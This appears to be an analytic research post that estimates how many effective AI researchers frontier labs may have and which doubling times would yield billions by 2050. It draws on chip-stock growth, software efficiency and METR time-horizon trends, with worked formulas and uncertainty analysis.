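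Four percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 800,000, enough to run 12 million digital workers at Epoch AI's median compute per worker. At the ten H100-hours that OpenAI's agents seem to use, the same hardware can run only 240,000.

The discount for work AI can't yet do matters even more. Tadepalli's model, again with $\sigma = 0.61$, gives the total research done by a group of AI systems and the roughly 10,000 people in frontier AI. Subtracting the people leaves the contribution of the AI systems in effective researchers:

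| Share of research tasks AI can do | With 12 million AI workers | With 240,000 AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| 60% | 91,000 | 63,000 |
| 80% | 520,000 | 160,000 |
| 96% | 7 million | 240,000 |

The calculation treats each AI worker as equal to a person on the tasks it can do, and ignores duplicated work and time spent waiting for experiments. In the top two rows, having 50 times as many AI workers makes little difference because only 10,000 people are available to do the rest of the job. The disagreement about compute per worker therefore hardly matters for now, though it matters a great deal once AI can do nearly everything.

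### Three starting values

An estimate of **10,000 effective researchers** fits the first row of the table. The 26% is the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did in August without close supervision. OpenAI's records lead to a similar number. If all 10,000 people in frontier AI used agents as much as OpenAI's researchers do, there would be 31,000 agent workdays for each day the people work. But OpenAI reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Counting an agent workday as a third of a human one, which is a guess, gives about 10,000. The number may already be out of date, since Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

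**100,000 effective researchers** would require AI to be able to do a little over 60% of the tasks. That is possible if much of the work people still supervise closely counts as work AI can do. A labour uplift of ten across the whole field would also give about this number, because each of the 10,000 people would gain the equivalent of nine more colleagues. Cotra's tentative figure for Anthropic is ten, but Kwa's is only 2.8, and other developers may be behind Anthropic. However, Cotra meant that people work ten times as fast, which is worth more than nine extra colleagues each.

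Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is 7 million digital workers, which would amount to 7 million effective researchers if each could do a researcher's whole job and OpenAI used all of them for research. Today's stock of chips is larger, and a 4% share of it would be enough to run that many if AI could do about 96% of the tasks and each worker needed as little compute as Epoch AI assumes. Neither condition seems to hold now. But if AI went from doing 60% of the tasks to 96%, the number of effective researchers would rise almost 80-fold on the same chips, so a starting value of 7 million could arrive quite suddenly.

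## The arithmetic: which doubling times give billions by 2050

Starting from 10,000, 100,000 or 7 million, the number of effective researchers can reach a billion by the end of 2050, 24 years from now, if it doubles often enough.

A quantity that starts at $N_0$ and has a constant doubling time $D$ doubles $t/D$ times in a period of length $t$, so

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

The number of doublings needn't be whole. In half a doubling time, the quantity grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, because growing by that factor twice doubles it.

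To find the doubling time that reaches a target $N^*$, divide both sides by $N_0$ and take the logarithm to base 2, which counts the doublings in a given increase:

$$D = \frac{t}{\log_2 (N^*/N_0)}$$

Going from 10,000 to a billion is a 100,000-fold increase, which takes about 16.6 doublings. Fitting those into 24 years, or 288 months, requires a doubling time of a little over 17 months.

| Starting number | Doubling time to reach 1 billion | Same, as growth per year | Doubling time to reach 10 billion |
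|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 months | 62% | 14 months |
| 100,000 | 22 months | 47% | 17 months |
| 7 million | 40 months | 23% | 27 months |

The top starting number is 700 times the bottom one, yet the doubling time it requires is only a little over twice as long.

Forecasts of AI growth often give a yearly growth factor $f$, which corresponds to a doubling time of $12/\log_2 f$ months. The 25-fold yearly growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* means a doubling time of 2.6 months. The rule of 70, a shortcut taught in texts such as *Growth Math*, divides 70 by the yearly percentage growth to get the doubling time in years. It works well for the 4% growth of human researchers (17.5 years, against an exact 17.7) but badly for the much faster growth considered here. For 62% a year it gives 13.5 months instead of 17.3, and for 25-fold growth it gives 11 days instead of 2.6 months.

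### Errors in the doubling time and in the starting number

Here is what the same formula gives for the end of 2050 at four doubling times:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 years | From 10,000 | From 100,000 | From 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 | 170 billion | 1.7 trillion | 120 trillion |
| 18 months | 16 | 655 million | 6.6 billion | 460 billion |
| 24 months | 12 | 41 million | 410 million | 29 billion |
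| 36 months | 8 | 2.6 million | 26 million | 1.8 billion |

The total in each row is proportional to the starting number, but tripling the doubling time from 12 months to 36 divides the total in every column by 65,536.

The starting number multiplies the result, so if it is twice too high, the answer is twice too high, whether for 2030 or 2050. The doubling time is in the exponent, so an error in it has a larger effect the more doublings there are. If the true doubling time is 10% shorter than 18 months, 24 years contain 17.8 doublings instead of 16, and the total is 3.4 times as large. If 80 doublings were expected, the same 10% error would change the total by a factor of over 400.

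METR's measurements of time horizons are a good illustration because they have a published doubling time and error bars, although they don't count researchers. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. METR gets the human times by paying people to attempt the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

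On those numbers, the doubling time is the more reliable part of the trend for a forecast of one or two years. But suppose the number of effective researchers doubles every 18 months, with the same errors of 10% in the doubling time and a factor of 2.3 in the level. By 2050, the error in the doubling time changes the total by a factor of about three, which is more than the error in the level.

Actual uncertainty about growth rates is wider than 10%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161 days. The two ends of this interval give results that differ by a factor of about 50 over five years and about 190 million over 24 years.

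### The date of the billionth researcher

Instead of asking how many effective researchers there will be in 2050, one can ask when there will be a billion. Rearranging the formula gives

$$t = D \cdot \log_2 (N^*/N_0)$$

Here the doubling time is an ordinary multiplier. If it is 10% too long, the wait is 10% too long, and that's all.

| Doubling time | Wait for a billion, from 10,000 | Year | Total at the end of 2050 if the rate holds |
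|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5 years | 2031 | $10^{28}$ |
| 7 months | 10 years | 2036 | $2 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 9 months | 12.5 years | 2039 | $4 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 12 months | 17 years | 2043 | $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 18 months | 25 years | 2051 | $6.6 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 24 months | 33 years | 2060 | $4.1 \times 10^{7}$ |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a recent doubling time of 3.6 months for AI time horizons, and METR finds a longer trend of 7 months since 2019. Both rates describe time horizons, and the number of effective researchers may grow faster or slower. Lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 9 months delays the date by seven and a half years and reduces the 2050 total by a factor of almost 300 trillion.

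When growth is fast, the starting number has little effect on the date at which the total reaches billions. Starting with 100,000 effective researchers instead of 10,000 brings that date forward by 3.3 doubling times, which is one year if the doubling time is 3.6 months and five years if it is 18 months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an undated scenario of this kind, in which the combined effort of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers keeps doubling until it passes that of the world's ten million or so human researchers, and then that of all 8 billion people. At 25-fold growth a year, it would pass the human researchers after 17 months and the whole population after three and a half years. At fivefold growth a year, the paper's conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human research effort, it would take only about twice as long, or about three years and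 seven years.

Giving the date when the number of effective researchers reaches a billion also assumes less about how long the trend lasts. A 3.6-month doubling time has to last only five years to reach a billion in 2031, and the following 19 years don't matter unless the number falls. The figure in the last column requires that doubling time to last all 24 years.

A 3.6-month doubling time cannot last until 2050. Over 24 years it would produce 80 doublings, an increase of about $10^{24}$, which would turn 10,000 effective researchers into $10^{28}$. Suppose each was one digital worker and an H100-equivalent could run 14.6 of them, Epoch AI's median estimate. At 700 watts a chip, they would use about 1,500 times the power output of the Sun. Even with a billionfold gain in efficiency, they would use more than 3,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A 7-month doubling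 time gives a total about 500 billion times smaller, which is still about 3 million effective researchers for every person alive today.

Extending today's fastest growth rates to 2050 does not give a believable number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects only one decade ahead, and it assumes that growth in research effort slows from 25-fold a year to an average of 12-fold if AI does not speed up its own software progress. It adds that most of the growth could fall within a short part of the decade.

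A growth rate that would give an absurd number of effective researchers by 2050 would usually pass a billion long before then. If the doubling time is under a year, whether there will be billions depends much more on how long the fast growth lasts than on the exact rate.

### Growth that changes speed

The formula for a constant rate extends easily to a changing one. If the doubling time at each moment is $D(t)$, then $1/D(t)$ is the number of doublings per year at that moment. Adding these up over the whole period gives the total number of doublings:

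$$\log_2 \frac{N(T)}{N_0} = \int_0^T \frac{dt}{D(t)}$$

On a plot of doublings per year against time, the area under the curve up to 2050 is the total number of doublings. From the same starting number, a short period of fast growth and a long period of slow growth give the same forecast for 2050 if their areas are equal.

If the number of effective researchers doubles every six months for five years, it goes through 10 doublings and grows from 10,000 to about 10 million by the end of 2031. If it then doubles every three years, the remaining 19 years add 6.3 doublings, which multiply the number by another 81 and bring it to about 830 million. The total is 16.3 doublings, an average of one every 17.6 months, although the number never grows at that rate.

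Reversing the order gives the same 830 million in 2050, but with only about 800,000 effective researchers at the end of 2045 and a thousandfold increase in the last five years. With the slow growth first, the number in 2040 would be far too small to suggest billions, while with the fast growth first it would already be much closer.

The length of the fast period has an enormous effect:

| Years at one doubling every 6 months | Effective researchers at the end of 2050 |
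|---|---|
| 3 | 82 million |
| 5 | 830 million |
| 7 | 8.3 billion |
| 10 | 270 billion |

Every two extra years of fast growth multiply the total by ten. Lengthening the slow period's doubling time from three years to four reduces the total in the five-year case from 830 million to about 275 million.

Growth may also fade gradually. Suppose it starts at two doublings a year and this rate halves every five years. The total number of doublings is then limited, however long growth continues, so the number of effective researchers approaches a ceiling. Starting from 10,000, the ceiling is 220 million, and the number in 2050 is about 150 million. If the rate takes seven years to halve instead, the number in 2050 is 3.3 billion. The two paths would be hard to tell apart in the first two years, when the numbers of researchers would differ by less than a tenth.

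Past data are little help in choosing between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR doesn't fit its measurements with a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR did compare exponential growth with linear growth and with hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better. That is good evidence about those six years, but it can't show when the growth will end.

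The same measurements show that growth can also speed up quickly. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of time horizons at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but Cotra raised the figure in case growth had sped up. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The interval around the new estimate was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the forecast much too conservative. The claim about 2050 requires assuming a doubling time for 24 years, and such an assumption can prove wrong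 within two months.

A sudden jump would be a tall, narrow spike in the same picture. If AI went from doing 60% of research tasks to 96%, the number of effective researchers could rise almost 80-fold on the same chips, according to the earlier calculation from Tadepalli's model. That is 6.3 doublings at once. Going from 100,000 to a billion takes 13.3 doublings, so the other seven could take 41 months each. A jump of this size would multiply the 2050 total by almost 80 whether it came in 2028 or 2048, provided growth was otherwise the same. An estimate of steady growth in chips and software would leave out such a jump.

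### An uncertain doubling time

Suppose a forecaster starts from 10,000 effective researchers and thinks that doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months are equally likely. The totals for 2050 are 170 billion, 655 million and 41 million. The median is 655 million, but the mean is 56 billion, about 86 times as large, because the 12-month case contributes over 99% of it.

Compounding makes the distribution of researcher numbers lopsided. Shortening the doubling time from 18 months to 12 adds about 167 billion effective researchers, while lengthening it to 24 months removes only 614 million, since the number can't fall below zero. The time needed to reach a billion is spread evenly, at 17, 25 or 33 years, so its mean and median are both 25.

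A more realistic calculation allows every doubling time in between. Let growth follow a bell curve centred on one doubling every 18 months, with a two-in-three chance that the doubling time is between 15 and 23 months. In terms of the continuous growth rate, which is $\ln 2/D$, this is 0.46 a year with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.10. The logarithm of the final number then also follows a bell curve, and its standard deviation is $\sigma t$, because an error in the rate accumulates every year. For a distribution of this shape, called lognormal,

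$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{(\sigma t)^2/2}$$

After 24 years, $\sigma t$ is 2.4 and the mean is about 18 times the median. The median is still 655 million, but the mean is nearly 12 billion. Four-fifths of the outcomes lie between 30 million and 14 billion. The chance of at least a billion is 43%, and the chance of reaching the mean is about 12%. Because the formula squares $t$, the gap widens mostly in the later years. The mean is 13% above the median after five years and about twice the median after 12.

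Investors face a milder version of this problem when they project savings over several decades, because stock markets grow more slowly than AI research labour and have longer records. *Geometric or Arithmetic Mean* finds that compounding at the arithmetic average of past returns gives forecasts that are too high, even when that average is an unbiased estimate of the true one. Compounding at the geometric average, the steady rate that would have produced the same final value, generally gives forecasts that are too low. Over 40 years the two forecasts can easily differ by more than a factor of two, and the gap widens as the estimate of the return becomes less precise.

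Good and bad years would produce a gap even if the long-run rate were known exactly. As *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed* shows, compounding returns that vary from one period to the next inevitably leaves the mean above the median, and more so when they vary a lot. But this kind of variation does much less harm than ignorance of the rate itself. Suppose a coin toss each year decides whether the number of effective researchers grows by a factor of 2 or of 1.2. The average yearly factor is 1.6, and each outcome is 0.4 away from it. *Multi-period Returns*, a Stanford text on investment, gives the median result after an even number of years $n$ as

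$$\left(e^2 - s^2\right)^{n/2}$$

where $e$ is the average factor (here not the constant 2.718) and $s$ is the distance of each outcome from it. With $e = 1.6$, $s = 0.4$ and $n = 24$, the median increase is about 36,500-fold, and 10,000 effective researchers become 365 million. The mean is 790 million, just over twice as many, because most runs of 24 tosses contain a fair mixture of good and bad years.

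If a single toss at the start instead fixes the factor for all 24 years, the result is either 170 billion or about 800,000, with a mean of 84 billion. Uncertainty about the doubling time of AI research labour is partly of this kind, because an estimate that gets the underlying rate wrong will be wrong in the same direction every year.

The mean also depends more than the other figures on cases that may be physically impossible. If a shortage of chips or power stops growth at 10 billion effective researchers, the mean for the earlier forecaster with three equally likely doubling times falls from 56 billion to 3.6 billion. The median stays at 655 million, and the chance of passing a billion stays at one in three.

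## Growth estimated from chips and software efficiency

The number of AI workers that a stock of chips can run rises each year because the stock grows and a worker of a given ability needs less computing. Multiplying the two yearly growth factors gives the growth in the number of workers, which can be converted to a doubling time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a calculation of this kind to get 25-fold yearly growth, or a doubling every 2.6 months. Newer measurements suggest slower growth, with a doubling every four to five months.

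### How the 25-fold estimate works

MacAskill and Moorhouse get to 25 in four steps:

1. The physical compute that goes into the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year.
2. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of given ability threefold a year. Effective training compute therefore grows 13.5-fold, which they round down to tenfold.
3. A gain in effective training compute makes a model of fixed ability cheaper to run by the same factor, so running efficiency also grows tenfold.
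4. The compute available for running models grows 2.5-fold a year, and 10 × 2.5 = 25.

Without the rounding in step 2, the result would be 34-fold.

The inputs to the first two steps are quite uncertain. AI companies rarely publish their training compute, so the recent data are mostly outsiders' estimates, and the 90% interval for growth in training compute between 2022 and 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The threefold efficiency gain comes from Ho and colleagues. Their *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a gain of 2.7-fold a year. OpenAI's models may have improved more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the efficiency gain over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was between 5-fold and 50-fold, or 1.5-fold to 2.7-fold a year, partly because GPT-3 seems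 to have introduced no major new algorithms. A threefold gain each year would have come to about 80-fold over the same period.

A variant of the estimate adds a further threefold yearly gain from post-training enhancements, which are improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools or to reason step by step. This raises growth to 75-fold a year, or a doubling every 1.9 months. The threefold figure is an informal estimate by Anthropic. It is hard to convert into a number of workers because many of these methods improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. If each AI worker computes for ten times as long, its research may improve, but the same chips can run only a tenth as many workers.

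MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless treat 25-fold as a lower bound, since making copies smarter, or letting them think for longer, can often get more research done than adding copies would. People do tend to use models close to the frontier, even though older levels of ability have become very cheap. This is a good reason to think that research effort grows faster than the number of copies could. But the lower bound is 25-fold only if developers could run 25 times as many copies each year, and it would be eightfold if they could run only eight times as many.

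### Does cheaper training make models cheaper to run?

Step 3 is the weakest part of the calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it in a footnote with two conflicting results. In one, for programs that play a simple board game, ten times as much compute in training could replace about 15 times as much during play. At that ratio, the number of workers would grow 37-fold a year.

The other is the less favourable result for language models described earlier. Because developers increase a model's size and its training data together, running efficiency improves only with the square root of training efficiency. A tenfold gain in training efficiency therefore makes running only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as efficient.

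Both cases fit one formula for the yearly growth in workers:

$$f = 10^{a} \times 2.5$$

Here $a$ describes how much of a training gain carries over to running. With $a = 1$, the number of workers grows 25-fold a year and doubles every 2.6 months. With $a = 0.5$, it grows about 8-fold a year and doubles every four months. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes between 10 and 100 times as much training compute, which corresponds to values of $a$ from 1 down to 0.5.

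Another problem is that most of the growth in effective training compute comes from bigger training runs. To turn a bigger run into workers that have the same ability but use less compute, a developer has to train a small model for much longer than would otherwise make sense. Villalobos and Atkinson found that each technique for using more training compute to reduce running compute saves about a factor of ten in total. A developer might get that saving once, but not every year. If only the threefold gain from better algorithms carries over, the number of workers grows 7.5-fold a year with $a = 1$ and 4.3-fold with $a = 0.5$.

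### Measuring the cost of running a model directly

A better method would skip the conversion and measure how quickly the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability falls. Gundlach and colleagues attempted this in *The price of progress* (2025), using GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. They took the fall in the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and removed the part that came from better hardware. Tadepalli gives their result as 1.17 log points (units of the natural logarithm) a year, which is an annual gain of $e^{1.17}$, or about 3.2-fold.

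That happens to match the 3.2-fold gain from the square-root rule, but the measurement is a rough one. The 90% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The data cover a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025, and the result depends strongly on which score the models have to reach. Tadepalli therefore combines it with three estimates of training efficiency:

| What the researchers measured | Gain per year | Weight |
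|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model with a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Training gains that are the same at every scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92 log points, or 2.5-fold, a year. Half the weight is on training gains, which aren't what the calculation needs, and counting them one-for-one is generous for the reason given above. Tadepalli includes the training estimates because they cover about a decade and measure compute without relying on prices.

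The last row is much lower than the others. To get it, researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular improvements. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more in larger training runs, such as the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the remaining factor of 2.6 did not depend on scale. If this is right, better algorithms and bigger training runs are not separate sources of growth, and progress in algorithms would slow if training runs stopped growing. Dropping the row would raise the average from 2.5-fold to about 3-fold.

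### Why prices fall faster than efficiency improves

Progress seems much faster when measured by price. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even the low end is almost three times the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found.

Part of the difference is cheaper hardware. By their estimate, the computing that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. A calculation that multiplies by the growth in computing capacity already includes this saving. The tenfold yearly price drop that MacAskill and Moorhouse give as further support for step 3 has the same double-counting problem. Their figure for hardware is 1.35-fold a year, and removing it reduces the tenfold gain to 7.4-fold and the total from 25-fold to about 18-fold.

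Prices can also fall because profit margins shrink. If a company charges $10 for something that costs it $2 to provide, and competition then forces the price down to $3, the price has fallen by 70% with no gain in efficiency. The most extreme price drops may be due more to where the comparison starts than to efficiency gains. The first model to reach a new score is sometimes very large and inefficient, so an ordinary successor can look like an enormous advance.

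Tadepalli also points to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, and to overtraining, in which they train a small model on far more data than usual. Both lower the price of a given ability but require more compute in training. The savings do raise the number of AI workers, since the same chips can run more copies of a smaller model, though they eventually run out.

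### Faster progress in training

Estimates of training efficiency, meanwhile, have gone up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, twice the figure in step 2. Its method, which is also used for Epoch AI's capabilities index, places models on a single scale of ability and then uses data on training compute to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better software. Tadepalli reports that software contributed 0.30 units a year and compute 0.27. If compute was growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, the yearly software gain was equivalent to a $5^{0.30/0.27}$-fold increase in compute, or about sixfold.

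One likely reason for the difference is that the older study measured only pretraining loss, which is how well models predict text after their first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Developers have made a lot of progress in the second stage, and a scale based on finished models includes that progress.

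Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outsiders' estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post about the announcement, that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

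If outsiders have also overestimated training compute at other companies, the 4.5-fold growth in step 1 may be too high. The 25-fold total could still be about right, because if compute contributed less to the improvement seen in the models, algorithms must have contributed more, and the product of the two could be similar. That could mean more AI workers, because algorithmic gains can make models cheaper to run without ever larger training runs.

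A sixfold gain in training efficiency gives at most a sixfold gain in running efficiency, and about a 2.4-fold gain by the square-root rule. The lower figure is close to Tadepalli's average of 2.5-fold. It also seems safer to use, because the sixfold figure includes post-training methods that make models compute for longer.

### How fast the stock of chips is growing

MacAskill and Moorhouse based their figure of 2.5-fold annual growth in hardware mainly on Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. They raised Epoch's figure slightly to account for chips missing from the data, such as Google's TPUs. As a check, they noted that AI companies' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year and that a dollar bought 1.35 times as much computing each year, which together suggest growth of about 2.7-fold a year.

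Data that include all the major chip designers show faster growth. The total stock of computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. But new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to an October 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

These figures are compatible because the nine-month doubling time is for the capacity added each quarter, while the seven-month doubling time is for all capacity installed so far. Epoch AI finds that additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. After such a surge, total capacity temporarily grows faster than the additions, because each year's additions are large compared with the capacity already installed.

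Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and by Epoch AI's estimate it had tripled during that year. In round numbers, then, the world went from 5 million to 15 million by adding 10 million. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock develops like this:

| Year | Added, in millions | Stock at year's end, in millions | Growth of the stock |
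|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 15 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 63 | 103 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 156 | 259 | 2.5-fold |

The 2026 row is close to the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI reported in November for the preceding year. So 2.5-fold a year is a reasonable figure for the next few years, even though the stock was growing faster when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. Chips wearing out would change little, because at this rate chips installed more than four years ago make up under 3% of the total.

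Growth in additions might be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some sign of this but can't distinguish it from chance or from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. But the computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If additions stayed at their 2026 level of 25 million a year, the stock would still grow 1.6-fold in 2027, but only 1.4-fold in 2028.

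The number of AI workers that chips can run depends on memory as well as computing power. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, and that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size would follow the slower of the two. The later finding that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year suggests that better hardware and serving software can add substantially to this growth. Multiplying that 4.6 by the 3.2-fold gain in running efficiency, which gives almost 15-fold growth in workers, would count some of the improvement twice, because better serving software also lowers the prices that Gundlach and colleagues used to estimate the efficiency gain.

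The leading developers' computing power is growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, partly because the company was taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started at 25% and grew fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be using all of it within three years. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's stock.

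### The doubling times that result

| Factor | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| Training efficiency, older estimate | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Training efficiency, Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Post-training enhancements | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Running efficiency, converted one-for-one | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
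| Running efficiency, square-root rule or Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| Running efficiency, Tadepalli's average | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Stock of chips | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| **AI workers, with post-training enhancements** | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| **AI workers, original estimate** | 25-fold | 2.6 months |
| **AI workers, with 3.2-fold running efficiency** | 8-fold | 4 months |
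| **AI workers, with Tadepalli's average** | 6.3-fold | 4.5 months |

The last two rows have the best support. Using the full interval from Gundlach and colleagues instead of a single figure gives growth of 3.9-fold to 17-fold a year, or a doubling time of three to six months.

All of these doubling times are much shorter than the 17 months needed to turn 10,000 effective researchers into a billion by the end of 2050. If effective researchers grew at the same rate as AI workers, their number would reach a billion in a little over three and a half years under the original estimate, and in just over six under the slowest row. Correcting the estimate therefore moves the date by less than three years, provided the growth lasts that long.

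But the number of effective researchers need not grow at the same rate as the number of workers, because the method holds the models' ability fixed. In the earlier calculation from Tadepalli's model, even 50 times as many AI workers made little difference while AI could do only 26% of research tasks, so doubling the workers every four months would achieve very little at that stage. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply their rate only once AI already matches human research effort, where it makes much more sense.

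Improvements in ability would add to this growth, but not at full speed, because developers can't use the same gain both to run more copies and to build better models. If they put everything into better models, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the square-root rule would make the newest model about 2.1 times as large each year. A stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year could then run only about 1.2 times as many copies of it, although each copy would be much more capable. In practice, developers divide the gains between the two uses.

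The method also assumes that a constant share of the compute for running models goes to research, but that share may be changing quickly. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was recently doubling about every month, far faster than anything in the table. However, researchers compete with customers for compute, and Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how Anthropic has started to report its division of compute, so outsiders may soon be able to track this share.

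Developers can't raise the growth rate for long by using a larger share of their compute to run AI researchers. If that share is now 4%, as Dean guesses, using all their compute this way would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25. That is 4.6 doublings, which would take about 21 months at the slowest growth rate in the table. It would also leave no compute for customers, training or experiments.

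## Growth measured in research performance

The estimates from chips and software hold the ability of each AI worker fixed. Other researchers have tried to measure how fast that ability is improving by timing AI systems against people on research tasks, studying one company from the inside, and asking staff how much faster they work. Several of the results double every three to five months, about as fast as the estimated number of AI workers. The match is mostly a coincidence, because these results are task lengths, scores or survey answers rather than numbers of researchers.

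### Time horizons

A model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is not a sharp limit. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, roughly along the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ describes how sharply success falls off.

In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and the newest Claude model in early 2025 had one of about 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or ten and a half doublings in six years.

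Growth has since sped up. Kinniment and colleagues, who reported the 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026, found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025, that is one every four months, which is close to METR's figure even though the tasks have changed.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's previous update, had already found growth that fast. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of developers' compute. While reinforcement learning uses only a small part, developers can increase its compute much faster than their total compute grows. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

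Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of ability it examined, including METR's time horizon. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves fitted any single measure about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

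### Why twice the task length is not twice the labour

If a model's horizon doubles from 8 hours to 16, and we assume $\beta = 1$ for simplicity, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 89% to 94%. This hardly matters to someone whose work consists of one-hour tasks. On 100-hour tasks, the success rate nearly doubles, from 7% to 14%, but the model still fails six times out of seven, and someone has to identify the failures.

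The effect on total labour depends on how many more research tasks AI can do with the longer horizon, and on what people still have to do. In Tadepalli's model with 10,000 people and unlimited AI copies, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 60% to 65% increases AI's contribution from 95,000 effective researchers to 138,000. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases the contribution from 3.7 million to almost 22 million. Nobody has measured how many percentage points each doubling of the horizon adds, but if it added five, it would multiply labour by less than 1.5 in the first case and by about six in the second.

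Time horizons also leave out the number of copies, which falls if the model with the longer horizon takes more computing to run.

METR's seven-month trend mostly describes software work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of the 170 tasks in the original set were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and 97 were software tasks of between a minute and 30 hours. Only seven were complex AI research tasks, each taking a person at least eight hours. Measurements are also least certain for the longest tasks, because, as Cotra points out, there are few of them and METR has more often had to guess how long people would take.

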